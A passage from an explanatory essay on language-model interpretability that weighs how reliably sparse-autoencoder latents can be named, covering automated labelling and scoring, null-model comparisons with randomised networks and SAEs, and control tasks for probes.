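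Whether a feature can be named can also depend on how much time and knowledge the interpreter has. Jedryszek and Crook first limited their language-model judge to 16 tokens of output, and it picked the odd one out only 17% of the time, even on latents known to track a single amino acid. With 512 tokens, it was right 97% of the time. Another of their latents fired on one amino acid in a short sequence typical of enzymes called kinases. Biochemists have a name for that sequence, but most people would see only a string of letters.

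### Why current counts cannot tell them apart

All four kinds of latent get the same low score, and the available checks can't reliably separate them.

One way to check whether a latent is an artefact is to retrain the SAE from a different random start and see whether the latent returns. Jedryszek and Crook found four latents that fired at places where proteins bind zinc, 6 to 13 times as often as the amino acids alone would predict. These latents and the one for kinases corresponded to known biology, but none had a close match in the other SAEs. One of the zinc latents had also failed the odd-one-out test. The direction behind Nanda's rare cluster did return every time, although nobody could explain it.

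A larger SAE may separate a mixture into its parts, but larger SAEs also split single concepts into finer ones, so a split doesn't prove that the original latent was a mixture. Further work can show that a latent was nameable all along, but not that it is unnameable, because someone might find a name later. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they studied, and the rest could belong to any of the four kinds.

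Some latents remain ambiguous after careful experiments. Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense latents that seemed to follow the topic of a text. One pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Pushing the model's activations towards one of the latents made the model write more about whatever topic that latent had been active on earlier in the text. One explanation is that the pair acts as a slot for the current topic, which is easy to describe. But the researchers couldn't rule out that the pair represents a single general property that stays the same across texts and that nobody has recognised.

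This makes an uninterpretable latent weak evidence of an alien concept. Suppose that 20% of latents defeat raters for one of the three ordinary reasons. If the model has no alien concepts, a randomly drawn latent fails with probability 0.2. If 10% of its latents stand for alien concepts, which always fail, the probability is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

A failure therefore favours the second hypothesis by only 1.4 to 1. A large sample could distinguish a 28% failure rate from a 20% one, but researchers don't know whether the ordinary rate is 20%. A model with no alien concepts and an ordinary failure rate of 28% would give the same counts.

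In Paulo and Belrose's sample, one latent in seven scored under 30%. If latents that stand for alien concepts always score that low, they make up at most about 14% of the latents tested. But people can learn to spot a pattern from a few examples before they have a concept for it, as Olah and colleagues did with high-low frequency detectors. Some latents that pass the odd-one-out test may therefore stand for concepts that the judges did not have before the test.

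## Automated labelling and the human categories it imposes

Language models write most of the labels in the literature, so the argument's second premise, that people can name most of the features, depends on how reliable these labels are. A language model can find an ordinary phrase for nearly any set of passages, whether or not the latent represents an ordinary concept.

### Sampling, prompting and scoring

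Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used labelling procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens through the models under study and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens to another model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked it to describe the pattern. They then tested the label on other passages.

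Three tests are common:

- In simulation, a model reads the label and predicts how active the latent is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. If the real values for "and the judge ruled" are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the model predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is about 0.97.
- In detection, a model reads the label and some whole passages, and decides which ones activate the latent. Usually half of them do, so guessing scores 50%.
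- In fuzzing, a model reads passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Guessing again scores about 50%.

On one large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. The typical label is therefore informative about its latent, but predictions based on it are often wrong.

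The same label can score very differently on different tests, so whether a latent counts as nameable can depend on the test. A label for web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because a model can easily tell a marked link from other marked text. It scored only 0.19 on simulation, because the model couldn't predict which parts of a link would activate the latent. Another label, for verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.

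All three tests use only the text a model reads, so they can also miss good names. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B write words related to reputation. Its label, based on the text that activates it, scored only 0.6 on detection.

### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

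The low scores don't show that the other neurons had no human meaning. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and GPT-4 failed to explain some neurons that the researchers found interesting. OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

High scores did not make labels reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all the text its label described and on no other text. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect their labels implied. SAE latents score much higher than neurons, but researchers still label them in a similar way.

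### The BERT illusion

Two years before researchers first used GPT-4 to label neurons, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a convincing label can depend on which text researchers use. For each neuron in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, they found the ten sentences that activated it most.

In Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a misleading name.

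Bolukbasi and colleagues studied 25 randomly chosen neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences, so they were not simply imagining the patterns.

Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and that each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be close neighbours, and they resemble one another even if the direction has no single meaning. The annotators found patterns just as often for randomly chosen directions. They also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with one finding 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

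SAE latents are inactive on most text, which may make them less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. But their label scores are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored latents from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing the corpus, the random draw of passages, the labelling model or the wording of the label. Average scores changed little; on Pythia, for example, mean detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora. But individual scores changed so much that, on three of the four tests, the ten best latents from one draw and the ten best from another overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed.

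The second premise is about the share of latents that people can name, so it is somewhat reassuring that the average scores are stable. But noise in the individual scores can still distort a count of latents above a cut-off. If every latent had a true score of 0.65 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, about 7% would score above 0.8 by chance.

### Strong examples and short phrases

The choice of passages shown to a labeller can make a messy latent look like a tidy human concept. In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, a labeller given only the strongest activations described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When given passages from the whole range of activations, it also included "buff" and the television character Buffy in its description. The second label scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the first. The latent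 seems to respond at least partly to a string of letters, which was not apparent from the strongest examples alone.

Broader samples gave better labels on average, but not always. For another latent, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. Passages from across its activation range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

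The prompt also limits the answer. Paulo and colleagues told the labeller to keep its interpretations "short and concise" and not to list several possibilities. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 10 to 20 tokens as the typical length, and Delisle and Tan asked for one sentence. Short labels are easier to use, but a concept that people have no word for may take a paragraph and several examples to explain. A labeller that has to answer in a short phrase will probably give the nearest familiar category.

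The labeller also learned its vocabulary from human writing. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, ask whether language models favour simple labels, such as the names of cities, and miss more abstract relations, such as the agreement between a subject and its verb. They leave this to future research. Human labellers would have some of the same biases, so using them instead would not remove the problem.

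Scoring is meant to catch these mistakes, but it works only if the test is hard enough that a familiar but inaccurate phrase predicts the latent's activity poorly.

### Contrast texts that are too easy

Most detection tests compare passages that activate a latent with random passages that don't. Suppose a latent is active on "bank" only when the word means the side of a river, and the labeller writes "the word 'bank'". Hardly any random passages contain the word, so the label gets a nearly perfect score. If the passages that don't activate the latent all used "bank" to mean a lender, the label would do no better than guessing.

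Vague labels can score well for the same reason. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent that was active on the words "said in a statement". The labeller described it as "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". Nearly any newspaper article would fit this description, yet it scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

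A balanced test also doesn't show how often a label would be wrong in ordinary text. Suppose a label fits 90% of the passages that activate a latent and 10% of those that don't. It scores 90% on a test where half the passages activate the latent. But most latents are active on less than 0.1% of text. If this one is active in one passage in 1,000, then 100,000 passages include 100 that activate it, of which the label fits 90, and 99,900 that don't, of which the label fits 9,990. Fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the label activate the latent, so the concept in the label and the latent don't pick out roughly the same cases.

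Harder contrast texts help test whether a label is specific to its latent. Delisle and Tan used passages in which the latent was inactive but another latent with a similar direction was active. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish a latent from similar ones.

### When one model writes and marks the label

The same model often writes the labels and scores them. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote each label and then used it to predict which passages would activate the latent. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the label.

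The scorer's predictions have to match the latent's recorded activity, so a bad label cannot pass on its wording alone. But when the labeller and the scorer are copies of one model, they may share associations that people lack. A phrase such as "formal contextual markers" might help the scorer find the right passages but be of no use to a human reader, in which case the latent would be nameable only for the model.

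Delisle and Tan had Qwen and Mistral, two models from different companies, test each other's labels. This should reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but not of any bias both models learned from human text. Tests that need no label, such as picking the odd one out, don't depend on how a label is worded.

### Three experts and 16,384 latents

The most detailed comparison of automated labelling with human judgement is in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a visual tool for finding out why a label fails. Three interpretability researchers used the tool on all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, it showed them 20 passages from across the range of activity, labels from three language models, and each label's scores.

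The experts sorted latents into five categories. A latent could be well explained, or it could be noise, with no visible pattern in its passages. The labels could have omitted a pattern in the wording, or one in the context. Finally, two latents could have split one concept arbitrarily. For example, one latent responded to words beginning with "sta" but not to "state", which activated another. Each had a reasonable label, and the expert noticed the problem only by comparing them.

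The 16,384 latents were too many for anyone to judge in an afternoon. Each expert made 138 to 168 judgements in about two hours, some of them provisional, and a classifier extended these judgements to the remaining latents.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained, all latents | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noise, all latents | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Labels missed a pattern, all latents | 5% | 9% | 9% |
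| Latents given a final category by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Well explained, judged by hand | 47% | 47% | 58% |
| Noise, judged by hand | 18% | 24% | 24% |

At face value, about half of the latents have a fitting label, and better labellers would provide one for only another 5–9%. But neither the noise rate from the experts' judgements nor the one from the classifier is a good estimate for the SAE as a whole. The rate roughly doubled when the classifier extended the experts' judgements to other latents, and the latents judged by hand were not a random sample, because the tool directed the experts to typical cases first and ambiguous ones later.

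The "noise" label is also an expert's judgement, made in about a minute. Kim and colleagues note that the category may include latents that mix concepts and latents that make sense only from the model's output. A concept that people lack could also look like noise.

To check the results, one of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the 233 latents that at least one expert had judged by hand. The author read Claude's reasons before making the final decision, so these reference labels are also partly automated. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' categories with the reference labels using macro-F1, a measure of agreement averaged over the five categories, with a maximum of 1. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the categories that the classifier extended from them scored 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier may do better on ordinary latents, because the reference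 set contains many that the tool had chosen for their difficulty.

Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with fixed score thresholds. These passed 84% of the well-explained latents in the reference set, but also passed 58% of the noisy ones. In the expert sessions, the experts and the classifier together accepted only 55–75% of the well-explained latents but correctly identified 67–87% of the noisy ones.

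The 58% figure is not a fair measure of how well label scores can work, because the threshold for the average score was 0.35, below the 0.5 or so that guessing gives. A stricter threshold would have passed fewer noisy latents, and probably fewer sound ones too.

The machine-written labels also influenced one expert, who read them before the passages. One latent was labelled "missing". The expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label, but later accepted it after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The expert reversed two other judgements in the same way. The two experts who looked at the passages first made no such reversals.

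### Correcting a pass rate

A threshold that passes many noisy latents makes good and bad SAEs look alike. Suppose, for illustration, that every latent is either sound or noisy, and that the labeller passes 84% of the sound ones and 58% of the noisy ones. If a share s of the latents are sound, then

pass rate = 0.84s + 0.58(1 − s)

| Share of latents that are sound | Pass rate | Share of passing latents that are sound |
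|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 27% |
| 50% | 71% | 59% |
| 90% | 81% | 93% |

In each of the three cases, a paper could report that most latents passed. A single pass is only about 1.4 times as likely under "sound" as under "noisy" (0.84/0.58).

Researchers who know the two rates can work backwards:

s = (pass rate − 0.58) / 0.26

A pass rate of 70% implies that about 46% of latents are sound. But this estimate depends heavily on how often the labeller passes noisy latents. If it passes 50% of them, the share of sound latents is 59%, and if it passes 65%, the share is 26%. A stricter test would be much more informative. If it passed 70% of sound latents and 10% of noisy ones, the overall pass rate would be 22% when a fifth of latents are sound and 64% when nine tenths are. Label scores would be easier to interpret if papers also estimated how often noisy latents pass.

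### Checks against people

Defenders of automated labelling can point out that its scores agree fairly well with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels described particular passages. The rank correlation between these ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Two smaller studies found closer agreement. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether labels were plausible without seeing the automatic scores. One agreed with the system in 38 of 40 cases and the other in 37. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), experts on AI systems that play the board game Diplomacy judged labels for 20 randomly chosen latents. In 85% of cases, the scores correctly predicted whether the experts would find a label interpretable, and in 75% they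 correctly predicted whether the experts would find it helpful.

Language models have also become better at labelling features. GPT-4 did worse than people in 2023, but Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's. Chiaburu and colleagues tested people on two latents from an image model, and a language model did better than the people at both describing the latents and predicting their activity.

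These results make it unlikely that most labels are nonsense. They are weaker evidence that the labels are the right ones, because people usually saw the label before deciding whether it fitted. The evidence would be stronger if people described the latents first and researchers then compared those descriptions with the machine's.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) named concepts before training a model to use them, instead of labelling the features of a trained model. They used an automated pipeline to build a library of over 33,000 named concepts from millions of documents, and studied whether people could interpret them. Such a study can show whether machine-written names make sense to people, but it can't show that an ordinary model, trained without the library, would have learned the same concepts.

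### Training labellers on activations

A newer approach trains the labeller with feedback from the model it describes. In *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a labeller wrote several candidate labels for each latent. Another model wrote texts to match each candidate, and the researchers measured how strongly those texts activated the latent. They then trained the labeller to produce labels like those whose texts activated the latent most strongly.

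For example, Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents, described one latent in Gemma 2 9B as code related to web development or programming instructions, but a text written to match that label did not activate the latent at all. The new labeller described it as references to the programming language Dart and its libraries, and a text about those activated it strongly.

He and colleagues also measured how well a model could use each label to write text that activates the latent. On two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the new labels scored 46% and 54.5%, compared with 21% and 28% for Neuronpedia's default labels. GPT-5's labels scored 39% and 49%, so a stronger general-purpose model can achieve most of the improvement without this training. Random contrast texts can't inflate this score, which makes the default labels' low scores more worrying.

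Other trained labellers have an easier target. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) compares new labels with existing ones and counts a match even when the two concepts only overlap or are directly associated. A labeller could therefore score well by repeating the existing labels' mistakes.

The labeller in *SAEExplainer* also first learned from Neuronpedia's labels, so it may reproduce some of their patterns. Its training reward is the highest activation among the texts that match a label, which favours labels that name a strong trigger, even if they omit most of what activates the latent. If a latent responded to all dogs, the label "golden retrievers" could receive the maximum reward.

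## Whether names also fit randomised systems

The argument's third premise is that the model learned the named features. But a label can also fit a latent because the text is already full of nameable patterns, or because the method finds such patterns in almost any large set of numbers. Researchers check for this with null models, which are randomised so that there is nothing learned to find. If names fit a null model as well as they fit the real one, a name alone doesn't show that the model learned a concept.

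### Random directions in image networks

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on networks that classify images. Researchers at the time often interpreted a unit by looking at the images that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions, each a random mixture of all the units in a layer, and found that the images had just as much in common.

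This test used random directions in trained networks, so it doesn't show that random networks have nameable features. It shows that people could find a theme in the top images for almost any direction, so a theme was no reason to think that a particular unit was special. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found much the same for sentences in BERT.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues used a stricter test and got a different result. They used images in which people had marked the area that showed each concept, and counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the areas where it was most active overlapped enough with the areas marked for that concept. They then applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, which replaced each unit with a random mixture of all of them without losing information. When they retrained the later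 layers, the network's accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, but the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%.

The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues found that the top images for some mixtures, such as one for heads, looked very consistent, but the match was poorer across the whole dataset. So a name that fits only a few top images is weak evidence compared with one that fits the whole dataset. They also found that detectors for objects and their parts appeared only after about 10,000 steps of training, which suggests that the network learned them. But the rotated layer still had detectors for a fifth as many concepts as the original, so even a strict test finds names for some random directions.

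### Sparse autoencoders on randomised language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model itself. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
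- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared

In the noise control, the model receives a different input each time the word "small" occurs, so there is no consistent pattern for a label to describe.

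For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen latents. The researchers scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, in which a model judges whether marked tokens fit a label. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for the trained and randomised versions. In the smallest model, the randomised versions did relatively worse.

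A good average label score is therefore very weak evidence that a model of this kind has learned anything. Some of the labels show how a concept can come from the labeller. One latent in a fully randomised model was most active on "Stark", in the town of Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In another randomised model, one latent's strongest activations were all on the word "small", and the label generalised this to adjectives describing size.

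### Token entropy and what averages hide

Heap and colleagues expected latents from the trained models to be more abstract, so they also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. They took the passages that activated a latent most and calculated what share of its total activation fell on each token. With p₁, p₂ and so on for these shares, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

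If all the activation falls on "small", the entropy is 0. If it is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is 3 bits.

This measure did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, which suggests that most of their latents responded to only one or a few words.

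A latent can have high entropy without being abstract. The noise control's latents had high entropy because they responded to many unrelated tokens. The trained version of the largest model stood out because some of its latents responded to many different tokens and still had labels that fitted. In the randomised versions, latents that responded to more varied tokens tended to have worse labels.

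An average score can hide this difference. Suppose half of a trained model's latents respond to single words and have labels that score 0.9, while the other half are abstract and have labels that score 0.7. In a random model, suppose three quarters of the latents respond to single words and have labels that score 0.9, while the rest are meaningless and have labels that score 0.5. Both models average 0.8, although only the trained model has well-labelled abstract latents.

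These numbers are invented, but they show why the study doesn't refute the third premise. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. But their results make some names much better evidence than others. A label such as "errors in code", which fits several different mistakes, is much harder to explain without learning than one such as "the word 'small'", which could fit a latent in a network that has learned nothing.

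### Why random networks have nameable latents

A random network can preserve patterns that were already in its input. Suppose the input is a sum of two directions, 2d₁ + 5d₂, and a layer multiplies it by a matrix of random weights, W. The result is

W(2d₁ + 5d₂) = 2(Wd₁) + 5(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but the same two features are present with the same strengths, so an SAE trained on the output can learn the new directions and find the old pattern. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps such as ReLU. In small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks with ReLU preserved this kind of sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. The researchers did not establish whether preserving or increasing this structure explains the results for Pythia.

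In text, the patterns in the input are already human categories, because people chose the words. A word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and the name of a concept. An SAE can therefore find many such patterns in a network that only preserves which word was in the input. A latent for one of these words meets half of Freiesleben's definition of representing a concept, because it is active when the word is present. It doesn't meet the other half, because a random network makes no sensible predictions for the latent to affect.

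Earlier controls had given more encouraging results. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues' work on a one-layer language model, where label scores clearly separated the trained model from a random one. They also cite a study by Adam Karvonen and others, which found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Chess concepts such as the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, have no token in a list of moves, so a model has to work out the position to represent them. A name for a latent in a chess model is therefore better evidence of learning than a name for a language-model latent that responds to a single word, since the word is already in the input.

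Label scores can also differ between trained language models. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons in a model designed to keep most of them inactive scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The difference suggests that the score depends heavily on how selective a unit is, and an SAE can make selective units out of a random network's activations too.

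### Recovering known features

A name can also mislead when the model has learned plenty but the SAE divides what it learned in the wrong places. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose underlying directions they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four popular SAE designs, each with the correct number of latents and the correct average number active at a time.

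When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had latents closely aligned with only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were present in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. A design can miss most features and still explain much of the variance because, in this set-up, the most common 8% of features account for just over half of it.

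These results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. The 7–9% recovery rate may not apply to language models, because the artificial features were random and independent of one another, unlike those in a real model, and TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations. The test also provides no evidence about names, because artificial features have no text for anyone to label.

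### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

On real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds that had random parts:

- In the Frozen Decoder, each latent's direction is random and never changes. The encoder still learns when to switch the latent on.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction starts out random and can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which means staying within about 37 degrees of it.
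- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder's weights are random and never change, so each latent measures the activation along a random direction. Training sets only the threshold for switching on and the decoder.

The main results are for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The label scores come from detection tests on 200 randomly chosen live latents, and the probing scores from sparse probing with a single latent. The editing test measured whether changing latents could alter one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

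| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Label score | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | not stated | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary says that its baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the interpretability and editing figures come from one baseline, the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and the probing figure comes from another, the Frozen Decoder. No single baseline did about as well as a trained SAE on every measure. In tests across three layers of two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

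Even the small gap in label scores is probably real. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a similar test five times on one SAE and calculated that a difference above about 0.016 is unlikely to be random variation. Still, a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is much smaller than we would expect if one SAE had found the model's features and the other had mostly random directions.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than its name suggests, however. Write r for a latent's random starting direction and u for any direction at right angles to it. The latent can move as far as

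0.8r + 0.6u

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A latent can therefore learn a great deal about a real feature while staying within its limit. This isn't the whole explanation, because the baseline still did fairly well with a much tighter limit. When the latents had to keep a similarity of 0.95 with their starting directions, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 with u, the editing score was still 0.68.

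Which half of the SAE is random matters more for names, because a label describes when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn to activate latents in nameable contexts, so a high label score isn't very surprising. The Frozen Encoder is the more relevant null model because it randomises what the label describes. It did much worse, and only about 30% of its latents had labels that scored above 0.7.

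That 30% is a useful base rate. If, for example, 90% of an ordinary SAE's latents passed the same threshold, a pass would be three times as likely for an ordinary latent as for one with a random encoder. A pass would then be some, but not strong, evidence that the SAE had found something better than a random direction.

The language models in these experiments were fully trained, unlike most of those in the study by Heap and colleagues, so some of the Frozen Encoder's nameable latents may respond to things the model learned. The results make a latent's name weaker evidence that the latent is one of the model's own units, but they don't show that the model lacks the named concept.

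### Latents that depend on the starting point

Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that many of an ordinary SAE's directions can stay close to where they started. After 5% of its training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had changed little. If the starting point matters this much, SAEs that start from different random numbers should find different latents.

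In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and matched each latent in one to a latent in the other. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder both gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 latents. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

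The proportion of shared latents depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. It was higher for older SAEs with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it.

Defenders of SAEs can point out that latents that recur across SAEs are easier to name. Paulo and Belrose labelled every latent in two of the nine SAEs, and those that appeared in more of the nine had higher detection scores on average. This would be expected if the recurring latents reflect real structure and many of the others are accidents of training. But many latents found in only one SAE also had good labels. One was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87.

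A latent that doesn't recur across SAEs need not be an artefact. If there are several reasonable ways to divide up legal citations, one SAE may group them by country and another by court. Jedryszek and Crook's zinc latents didn't recur, yet they matched known biology. Conversely, a latent that recurs in every SAE may still reflect the text rather than anything the model learned, because all the SAEs received the same text through the same model. Recurrence rules out the SAE's random starting point as the source of a latent, but ruling out the text requires a comparison with a randomised language model.

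### Control tasks for probes

Probes need null models too, because a probe can learn its task from the labelled examples without finding much in the model. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which can learn that "walk" is a verb by memorising the word, even if the activation contains nothing about the word's role in the sentence.

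Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might be a preposition every time, for instance. Since no rule of language connects words to these labels, a probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

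selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective, which is a good reason to prefer simple probes.

Low selectivity can be hard to interpret. A probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective method in the paper, although other tests there suggested the opposite. The probe may not be solely responsible for its success on the control task, because activations that make each word easy to identify also make random labels easier to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label,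 so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

A control works better when it targets the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 probes tested this way outperformed their controls, so they had detected something besides position.

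Control tasks randomise the labels but leave the model trained, so they can't show whether training put the information there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes a property, but a randomised network also encodes a lot about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a completely randomised version of BERT could predict, to some extent, whether film-review sentences were positive or negative. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the scan found areas that seemed to respond to emotion.

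Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the salmon's apparent brain activity, but not a probe's success on a random network when the words themselves carry the information. To address this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If training makes no difference, the real network has a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of scoring higher than all of 20 copies. Comparing real networks with randomised copies eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

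### Probes for arbitrary combinations

Probes can also find properties that hardly anyone would call concepts, such as the exclusive or (XOR) of two properties, which is true when exactly one of them is present. For example, the XOR of "mentions Alice" and "is a positive review" is true of positive reviews that don't mention Alice and negative reviews that do.

A model that has a direction for each of two properties doesn't automatically have one for their XOR. With one property on each axis, the four combinations form the corners of a square. The two corners where the XOR is true are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear probe for the XOR should therefore fail unless the model computes something beyond the two properties.

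Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, set out to disprove a claim by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that language models represent such XORs, but the experiments supported it. Linear probes could read XORs of apparently unrelated properties, even when the model had no obvious use for them.

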